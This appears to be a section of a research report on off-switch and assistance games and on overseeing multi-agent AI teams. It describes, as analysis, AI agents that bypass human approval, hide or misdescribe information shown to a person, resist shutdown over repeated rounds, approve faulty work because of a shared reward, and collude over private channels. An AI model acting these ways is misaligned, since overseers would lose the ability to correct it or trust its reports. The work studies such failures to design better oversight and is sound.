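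The AI can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. The person gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only team optimum. The AI bypasses the person half the time, and in half of those cases it runs code that the person would have refused if they had known what it was. Bypassing the person still raises the expected payoff because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version and a lot of good on the right one.

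In the earlier sections, learners often got stuck because no agent could improve the joint policy alone. Here, an AI that always asks the person can reach the team optimum with a single change to its own policy. Ordinary learning from the shared reward would probably find that change, so successful learning would lead the AI to consult the person less.

### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues call an agent's observations *redundant* if they add no information about the state to what the other agent observes. There is an optimal joint policy in which the AI always asks if its own observations are redundant, and one in which it never asks if the person's are. An agent who knows everything the other knows about the state can therefore make the decision, even without knowing the full state.

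In the original off-switch game, the AI has redundant observations. In the simplest such case, the person knows exactly what the AI knew when it asked, so the information structure is partially nested and the person learns nothing new from the request.

You can turn the File Deletion Game into either case. If the person can see which kind of code the AI has, the AI can always ask, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the AI can see the version number instead, the payoff is also 2, but the AI never needs to ask. The person therefore makes every decision in the first design and none in the second. A message from the AI works as well as letting the person see the kind of code. If the AI can say "legacy" or "modern" when it asks, the person can again make every decision.

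It would be natural to expect that an AI asks more often as the person learns more, or as the AI itself learns less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both. The first has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. The person approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person sees the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. The person now approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoff rises to 4/3. This rule is right for type B code, but if applied to type A, the person would refuse on version 1.0, where the code helps, and approve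 on version 1.1, where it does harm. If the AI still always asked, the payoff would be 7/6.

In the second counterexample, an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

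An AI that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs should fix them without asking when there are many and ask otherwise, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", the best policy is to ask only when there are few bugs, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3. The AI knows less but asks a third of the time instead of two thirds, because fixing the bugs is worth doing on average when there are some or many, even for an expert.

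Limiting messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the AI makes one of three observations. The AI should always ask if there are no messages or three possible messages. With two, they find that it should ask only after two of the observations, which can be arbitrarily rare, and act alone after the third. With the payoffs they give, the AI would do equally well by always asking and using one message for two observations. But making one of the positive payoffs 50% larger breaks the tie in favor of asking less, so their conclusion holds. In another of their games, removing the person's ability to send messages reduces how often the AI asks from 40% of cases to 20%.

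In all these examples, information changes which combinations of circumstances the team can act in and which it can avoid. The team picks the best available option, and the payoff doesn't favor options with more requests. If both sides play optimally, a better dashboard for the person will therefore give the team a payoff at least as high as before, but the AI may not ask the person more often.

### A request that the person does not read as a signal

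In the team optimum of the File Deletion Game, a request reveals that the code is modern. The person would give the same answers without noticing this, but in other games the outcome depends on whether the person notices what a request reveals. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is broken, which the operator cannot see from the floor. For this operator, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks the bracket is broken with probability 0.3, so the retrieval seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

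The robot can only proceed or ask, and asking lowers the team's reward by 100. It doesn't know what the operator cares about, but it believes there is a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous retrieval.

If the operator treats a request as routine, the retrieval still seems to be worth 49, and the operator approves it. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot carries out the retrieval without asking, even when it knows that the bracket is broken. Now suppose they agree that the robot will ask only when the bracket is broken. The operator then learns of the danger from the request, and an operator who cares about it stops the robot. This raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

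The silent robot is a coordination failure, unlike the team optimum in the File Deletion Game. It is an inferior person-by-person optimum, like that of the two inspectors who always voted to run the machine, because neither side can fix it alone. A robot that starts asking loses 100 for an approval it didn't need, and an operator who starts taking requests seriously changes nothing, because the robot makes no requests.

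Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the bracket stays broken. The operator can learn from accidents, since 90% of retrievals from the broken shelf end in a way that never happens with a sound shelf, but each accident is a large loss. Asking can also help even when the operator will approve this time, if the operator takes the request into account in the next round. Tong proves that this is better than never asking if the probability that the operator would want to stop the robot exceeds 100/(840γ), where γ is the weight on the next round's payoff. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 13%, compared with 12% if the operator responds immediately.

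Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can even lower the payoff if the person ignores what the AI's request implies. In one of their examples, the person can't tell a safe situation from a mixed one and approves in both, while the AI cancels the bad cases it recognizes, so the expected payoff is 1/2. Once the person can identify the mixed situation, they refuse every case in it, including those the AI knew were good, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. An AI that maximizes the shared payoff would therefore prefer this person to know less.

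### Changing what the person sees

Emmons and colleagues study when an AI would act on such a preference. By their definition, an action *interferes with observations* if the AI could have taken another action that gave the person more information and had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward. They find that an AI that shares the person's goals exactly can have three reasons to interfere.

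One reason an AI might hide information from a person whose reward it shares is to pass on something only the AI knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and installs one of them. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. If two of the six available versions are compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list picks a compatible one a third of the time. If the AI hides the four incompatible versions, the person always picks a compatible one, even without knowing that the AI has edited the list.

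Each hidden entry takes information away, but a person who knows the AI's policy can tell from the edited list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. In some games, every optimal joint policy includes interfering actions, but every game has an optimal joint policy in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere. The AI never needs interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited free messages that the person understands.

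An AI may also give a person a false description to find out what they want. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers in a cluster, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). The AI will later have to choose between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs) on this person's behalf, and it doesn't know which kind they prefer. If the person simply picks the machine they like better, the AI's best response can be to display one of the two CPU machines as a GPU machine and see which one they take. The person could avoid this by agreeing on a code with the AI, such as choosing the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", or much more simply by stating the preference in a message.

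The last reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to choose between two options for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary gives only the better option. In the model, the person picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in expected value, so they make more mistakes when the difference is smaller. With the summary, d is 4, and the person chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when d is 1 and 99.9% of the time when d is 7, and earn 3.86 on average, so the AI should show the summary.

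This benefit comes from the assumed pattern of mistakes, not from the manual's length, which the calculation leaves out. If the person made many more mistakes, with d divided by ten in the formula, the manual would be better, at 2.60 compared with 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every level of error there is some game in which the AI should interfere, but this doesn't make withholding information a good general policy for people who make mistakes.

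The AI uses the edited list to signal to the person. The false description works only because the person takes it at face value, and the short summary works only because of the kind of mistakes the person makes. An observer who saw only that the AI had withheld something could not tell these three cases apart, or distinguish any of them from an AI hiding its own bad work.

Emmons and colleagues also ran simulations of a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number, and the AI sees the second for some or all of the products. The AI can hide products, and the person then chooses from the rest. If the AI sees all five second numbers, hides the products with the lowest ones, and the person always picks the highest first number that is still visible, you can calculate the expected payoff exactly:

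| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

Hiding a few products helps because it gives the person some of the AI's information, but hiding four leaves the person unable to use any of their own. If the AI could report its numbers directly, the expected payoff would be 1.48.

The simulated person sometimes chose badly. When their choices were almost random and the AI saw two of the second numbers, the AI did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself. As the person became more reliable, hiding many products did more harm. An AI with no private information did worse with each product it hid, while one with more private information had reason to hide more, up to a point. These results come from one simple game with a simulated person, so they show how the trade-off works but not how large it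 would be for real users.

### When the best joint policy avoids oversight

The comparison with Witsenhausen's problem is this report's own; neither Garber and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues make it. Their games and Witsenhausen's problem all have nonclassical information structures. Witsenhausen's first controller spends effort to make the state easy to recognize, and the AI that hides products gives up some of the person's information to improve the remaining choice. Both accept a direct loss to improve the other agent's decision, which would be unnecessary if the agents had a good enough channel for messages.

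Unlike Witsenhausen's problem, the off-switch examples are small enough to solve by checking every joint policy, although Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard in general. More importantly, the objective in Witsenhausen's problem includes everything the designer cares about, so a policy that scores better is better for the designer. The payoff in an off-switch game leaves out oversight. If the designer values asking the person for its own sake, the team optimum can be a degenerate solution that maximizes the payoff without that oversight.

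Better learning algorithms would not solve this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn a good policy over repeated interactions, measured against a fraction of the reward the best joint policy would have received. As such learners get closer to the optimum in the File Deletion Game, the AI will ask about legacy code less often.

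If the payoff captures everything the person wants, they would choose in advance to let the AI run legacy code without asking. But Garber and colleagues note that payoff functions often can't express all of someone's preferences. The person may also want to catch errors in the payoff function itself, which they can't do if the AI acts without asking.

In the File Deletion Game, requiring the AI to ask every time lowers the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1. If the AI can name the kind of code in its request, the payoff rises to 2 and the person still makes every decision. The requirement lowers the payoff most when the person has to decide without knowing what the AI knows.

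*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes that agents should not trade oversight off against their task. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper considers agents that can either shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with their own reward so that it is always more than twice the highest ordinary reward. It proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in all problems of this kind. It instead proposes ranking separate objectives, so that the task counts only after the safety objectives are satisfied. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that ranked asking above everything else would always ask, and the payoff would be 1 unless the AI could also say what it knew.

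### A wrong payoff or a fallible person

All of these results assume that the AI and the person have exactly the same payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the AI's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the AI's action is worth −6, but a programming error makes the AI rule out every value below 1. The AI then expects a rational person to approve, so it sees no benefit in waiting. If it thinks the person might refuse by mistake, it prefers to act at once. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module is correct, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

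The same problem can arise without a programming error, because an AI that has learned a lot about someone is less uncertain about what they want. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it might conclude that you are biased against admitting your true taste. Designers can't simply make the AI extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

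People also make mistakes, and an AI that knows this has less reason to defer. If the robot's action is worth 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 otherwise, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, then waiting for the answer is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, compared with 1 for acting at once. The robot should therefore wait if e is below 39%. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if e is below about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

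They derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over its next best choice is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast this probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answer depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

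A robot can also be impossible to correct because it interprets the person's actions too literally. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block on the side, while shape B needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. If the robot's probability for shape A is b, seeing the person place a block on the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.25, the new probability is only 0.4, so the robot completes shape B. Placing a block on top would only confirm shape B, so a person who wants shape A has no move that stops the robot from building shape B.

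The alternative is a robot that expects the person to choose moves for what they reveal. A block on top would make the literal robot certain that the person wants shape B, so this robot expects anyone who wants B to place a block there. It therefore takes a block on the side to mean shape A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to an optimal joint policy after one round in games where every goal has a distinguishing move of this kind. The robot would be wrong if a person who wanted shape B placed a block on the side without meaning anything by it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have criticized such robots for relying on assumptions about the person, but argue that they give people more control because they respond more strongly to what people do.

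### The price of asking, and more than one round

The original off-switch game has no penalty for waiting, but people take time to answer. In the first example, waiting was worth 1.8 more than acting at once, so the robot would stop asking if each request reduced the reward by more than that. Freedman and Gleave point out that few people would want a robot that asked before picking up every mug, and a person who oversees many agents has even less time for each request. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an AI that asks only when it is really unsure may still avoid the worst outcomes.

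*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a game whose rules limit when a person can correct an AI. At each step, the AI chooses to play or ask while the person chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI plays, its action goes ahead whatever the person chose. The person can correct the AI only if it asks while they are overseeing. The game represents systems that act too quickly or too independently for forced intervention to be practical, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask.

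Repeated decisions give an AI another reason to resist shutdown, because it can't be useful later if it is off. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a game lasts 100 rounds. In each round the AI can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1, but it doesn't know these values. In the first round it proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, skip this round and propose b in the next.

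The AI disobeys here because "shut down" is the person's only way to reject a proposal, so the command may mean only "not a". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI on. A person who knows that b is worthwhile will now say "wait", so the AI can infer from "shut down" that it has nothing better to offer. It therefore no longer has a reason to disobey.

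## What an overseer of many agents needs to see

The off-switch results concerned one person and one AI with the same payoff. A developer who runs fifty agents can't answer every request, so other models often do much of the checking. They approve work, pass on reports and decide which problems reach a person. An overseer of this kind, whether a person or a model, is one more participant with its own observations and its own reward. Its designer has three things to decide:

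- what the overseer observes
- what the agents observe of one another and of the overseer
- whether the overseer shares the agents' reward

### A checker that earns more by not looking

Suppose some agents write software changes and a checker approves or rejects each one. One change in five is faulty. Inspecting a change always reveals whether it is faulty, but takes effort worth 0.1. The developer gives the whole team, including the checker, a reward of 1 for every approved change and nothing for a rejected one. The developer gains 1 from each sound change that is approved and loses 5 from each faulty one.

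| Checker's policy | Team's average reward | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything without looking | 1 | −0.2 |
| Inspect, and approve only sound changes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |

The checker gets the most reward by approving everything. This policy defeats oversight, yet it is also the team optimum. Better observations would not help, because honest checking would yield only 0.8 even if inspection did not reduce the reward. The other agents also benefit when the checker is lax, and if careful work takes effort, they have no reason to do it.

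The problem comes from what the reward measures. Zeng and colleagues also trained a generator and an evaluator on a shared reward, but that reward was for correct answers, so the evaluator gained by catching mistakes.

The developer could instead reward the checker separately, with 1 for each correct verdict. Approving everything would then earn 0.8 and inspecting would earn 0.9. But if the agents improved until only one change in twenty was faulty, approving everything would earn 0.95, so the checker would stop inspecting. The developer would still want the inspections, because it would get 0.85 with them and 0.7 without them.

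Rewarding correct verdicts also requires someone to know which verdicts are correct. It takes less work to keep the original reward, have a person re-examine a random tenth of the approved changes, and subtract a penalty for each fault found. Inspecting becomes the better policy once the penalty exceeds 15 if one change in five is faulty, or 30 if one in twenty is, because a checker that doesn't inspect is less likely to be caught when faults are rarer.

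Removing a bad incentive may not be enough to change agents' behavior once they have adapted to it. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that language-model agents that had come to accept each other's unverified work often kept doing so after the reward for it stopped.

### How information becomes hidden

Economists call a situation like the checker's a *principal-agent problem*. A principal delegates work to an agent that knows more about the work and may want something else. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this idea to systems in which a supervising model divides a task among subagents. Suppose the task is to investigate a company, and one subagent searches the court records. Its information becomes hidden in stages:

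1. **Prompt and tools:** The subagent gets its own instructions and access to the court database. It reads hundreds of pages that no other agent sees.
2. **Context window:** A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and what one agent has read does not pass automatically to the others. The supervisor receives a short report.
3. **Reasoning:** The subagent decides which cases matter. The supervisor usually doesn't see this reasoning, and the explanation in the report may not match it.
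4. **Summary:** The person in charge reads the supervisor's account of the report, so a case that the subagent left out has now disappeared twice.

Asking for everything quickly becomes impractical for the supervisor. If twenty subagents each read 100,000 tokens, the supervisor would have to read two million, and models tend to overlook material in long texts. If the supervisor is a person, checking the work may take longer than doing it. Even full access would leave some information hidden. Researchers can rarely say what computation a model's weights carry out, although they can read the numbers, and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that isn't text.

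Hidden information can do harm even when everyone's interests are aligned. Witsenhausen's controllers and Park and colleagues' models both did worse with divided information, although they shared a goal. A truthful subagent can leave out the decisive case because it doesn't know what the other subagents found. Rauba and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that agents with aligned interests will report truthfully and that hidden information is therefore harmless in itself.

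When interests do differ, economists distinguish two problems. In *moral hazard*, the principal can't see what the agent does, as when a subagent skips the tests and reports that they passed. In *adverse selection*, the principal can't see what kind of agent it has, as when a model behaves well in evaluations just so that it will be deployed. Monitoring and rewards based on results can help with moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for evaluations that are hard for a badly behaved model to pass. Rauba and colleagues' paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and its evidence that models have conflicting goals comes mainly from other researchers' tests in simulated settings.

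What an overseer can see also depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A single organization that governs all the agents can impose controls on the whole system. Several organizations that share a platform have to agree on common rules, and none can impose controls alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. A company could therefore require complete logs from its own purchasing agent but probably not from a supplier's agent.

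### What agents do when they can watch one another

An overseer can also decide what the agents see of one another. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this with ten copies of a small language model that played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions, so that with all 90 every agent could see the past actions of every other.

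In three games, the action that appealed to an individual agent was also broadly good for the group. More links improved the group's results in two of these games and made no clear difference in the third. In the other three games, agents could benefit at the group's expense, for instance by leaving others to contribute to a common fund, and the group's results tended to get worse with more links. In the simplest common-fund game, the group did best with no links, because agents that saw low contributions copied them.

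The pattern was not always smooth. In a version where the fund paid out only above a minimum total, the group's score was 3,628 without links and 3,057 with 40. It recovered to 3,572 with more links, then fell to 2,793 when everyone could see everyone. Seeing others can spread free riding, but it can also help agents reach a minimum together. The evidence for the overall pattern is also modest, because with three games on each side, chance alone would produce such a clean split one time in twenty.

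Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. The arrangement mattered little when individual and group interests agreed. In the other three games, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, which scored 13% to 33% below the best. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each cluster settled into their own bad habits and learned too little about the rest of the group.

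The effect of disclosure also depends on the model. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of agents trade goods, each trying to maximize its own gain. In one condition, agents knew only which goods their partner preferred, and in another they knew exactly how much their partner valued them. Knowing the exact values lowered total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but raised them from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5. Exact values help agents find a good trade but also show each agent how much more it can demand. In an auction, disclosing all values reduced total gains for Claude Opus 5.5 from about 95% to 64%, as buyers and sellers named prices too far apart to trade.

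### When everyone can see the punishments

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied an overseer that the agents could bribe. Each of its 4,320 games had five players and 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and could contribute some to a common project. Depending on the game, each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, so contributing gained points for the group but lost them for the contributor. One player, the leader, saw all contributions and could fine the others. Fined points left the game, so fines directly reduced the group's earnings.

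In some games, players could offer points to one another, including to the leader. In others, the researchers also replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point per round. They ran each version with and without disclosure, which showed everyone all past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. They instructed all the model players to maximize their own earnings, and made some leaders responsible for the group's earnings as well.

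The free rider reduced the group's earnings in all six combinations of model and leader instructions, and by a larger percentage with disclosure each time. The following table shows average group earnings per round in the games with the free rider:

| Model | Leader's goal | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | 72.2 | 61.2 | −15.2% |
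| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | 66.7 | 58.5 | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group earnings first | 74.7 | 72.1 | −3.5% (possibly chance) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | 60.7 | 58.0 | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | 60.2 | 56.5 | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group earnings first | 61.5 | 56.2 | −8.6% |

When players could make offers but there was no scripted free rider, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% in one of the six combinations and raised them by 9.1% in another. The other four changes were small enough to be due to chance.

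In games without the scripted player or disclosure, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders that offered them points 70% to 81% less than those that didn't, even when the leader had instructions to put the group first. Disclosure let the other players see that free riding with a bribe went largely unpunished. In games with the scripted player and a leader that pursued only its own earnings, members' average contributions fell from 6.3 points to 3.2 with disclosure. Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered bribes, but disclosure still reduced their contributions under two of the three kinds of leader.

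Baltaji and Varshney disclosed the contributions, offers and fines together, so they can't tell which of these did the harm. Only the players saw this information, and none of them could overrule or replace the leader. A person outside the game could have read the same record and removed a corrupt leader without showing the players anything. The study is therefore evidence against showing agents every failure of enforcement, but not against giving an overseer a complete record.

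### Private channels and audits

In *COLOSSEUM* (2026), Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues tested whether some members of a team would work together at the others' expense. In one task, six agents act for software engineers. They discuss a list of jobs, then each chooses one. The shared reward is higher if they complete more jobs and lower if two agents choose the same one. An agent's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected group, so a positive number means the group did better for itself than the others did.

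Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. Another model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and across the 19 models tested, its ratings averaged 0.51 points higher with the channel. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the researchers could not detect a change in what the agents did. A larger test of GPT-4.1 mini did find an increase of 2.18, but the researchers had chosen this model because its earlier result was high.

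They also acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra capacity to communicate. Two colleagues with an additional channel might coordinate better even if everyone could read it. Comparing the private channel with a public one of the same size would help distinguish the two effects.

The communication network also mattered. In some tests, the researchers told two agents to form a coalition and to influence the others by claiming authority. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced the coalition's average regret from 8.2 to 3.1 in a star-shaped network, where one agent connects all the others, but raised it from 3.6 to 9.4 in a random network. Nakamura and colleagues attribute such increases to colluders choosing the same job. These figures are rough because each combination was run only five times. In a meeting-scheduling task, agents often rejected false claims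 about different colleagues when everyone was at most two steps apart, because they could check with others nearby.

An overseer needs to watch some agents more closely than others. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of distributing supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of department agents.

Auditing had a clearer effect. In 40 pairs of runs with a coalition instructed to serve itself, a monitor read the private channel and posted reports of any collusion to the public board. The coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. Because the monitor also exposed what it read, the test does not show whether a silent monitor would have worked. In a separate test, every agent received a tamper-proof record of when a colleague was available. The share of agents that believed a false claim about that colleague fell from 8 in 40 to none.

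### Who could have prevented the harm

An overseer that sees everything may still be unable to stop a bad outcome. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines oversight by agents' ability to prevent harm. An agent is *responsible* for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it occurred, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm, no matter what the others did. A system has *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome that can occur has at least k responsible agents.

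One example has three factories and three lakes. The first factory must dump its waste in lake A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in C or A. The fish in a lake die if two factories use it. If all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is responsible if they die. If the factories take turns, one is responsible for the deaths only in some cases. Suppose the first chooses A. If the second chooses B, the third can save the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. If the second chooses C, the third can only decide which lake's fish die, so it isn't responsible. The second isn't responsible either, because the third could still have killed fish by choosing A if the second had chosen B.

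Now suppose that one company controls the second and third factories and sees what the first one does. If the first chooses A, the company chooses B and C, and if the first chooses B, the company chooses C and A. It can always save the fish, so the system has peer 1-oversight. If the company had to decide without knowing the first factory's choice, no plan would be safe in both cases.

The second version has six factories, two for each pair of lakes, and four loads of waste kill the fish in a lake. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If either agent puts one load in each lake, the other can add at most two more to any lake. Each agent could therefore have prevented any harm on its own, which gives peer 2-oversight. Here, neither agent needs to see what the other did.

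Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control provides peer k-oversight, some division among only k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding one. They assume that agents can see all earlier moves, but the subagents described by Rauba and colleagues rarely can.

The definition covers ability but not motive. Two checkers that can each block a faulty change provide 2-oversight of faulty changes. But if both earn a reward of 1 for every approved change, both will approve every change, including the faulty ones.

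### Prompted models and trained teams

All the experiments above used prompted models. The agents could adapt to what they saw during a game, but nobody trained them on its rewards. Their behavior came from their earlier training and from instructions, which in most cases told each agent to pursue its own payoff. The results can help predict how similar models will behave if a company deploys them together, but they do not show what training on a shared reward would produce.

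Such training could change the results a lot. In Baltaji and Varshney's game, players gain by free riding because a contributor gets back only 0.3 to 0.7 of each point. If every player received the group's total earnings instead, each contributed point would add between 0.5 and 2.5 to everyone's reward, so players would no longer gain by free riding. The checker's problem would remain, because approving everything is best for the whole team. Training on the team's total reward would probably make the checker less strict.

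Zeng and colleagues' evaluator is the closest to an overseer among the agents that researchers trained in teams on a shared reward, but its reward gave it no reason to approve bad answers.

### Sharing information or keeping agents apart

If a team has a shared reward that captures what the designer wants, giving the agents more information can't make the best joint policy worse and can make it much better. Agents with access to the same records can also catch one another's errors. The case for separation therefore depends on whether the reward is wrong, the agents' interests differ, or the agents use the additional information badly.

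Reviewers are a good example of the last problem. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third copy the first verdict, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The reviewers can still share evidence, as long as they don't see each other's verdicts until everyone has voted.

It can also be harmful for the checker to know the overseer's plans. When the overseer re-examines one change in ten at random, the checker has a reason to inspect every change. But if it knows in advance which changes the overseer will re-examine, it only needs to inspect those.

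These examples suggest sharing facts about the task more freely than facts about other agents' conduct. For the software team, that means giving every agent the specification and the test results, hiding the reviewers' verdicts until all have voted, and choosing what to spot-check after the work is submitted. The overseer can still see the complete record, because their access can be set separately from the agents' access.

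Agents that can't talk to each other may duplicate work or miss a fact that another agent has. Separation is also hard to enforce, because agents can signal through their actions, as in Witsenhausen's problem. Two coding agents, for example, could signal through the files they both edit. An overseer that closes a communication channel therefore still has to watch what the agents do.
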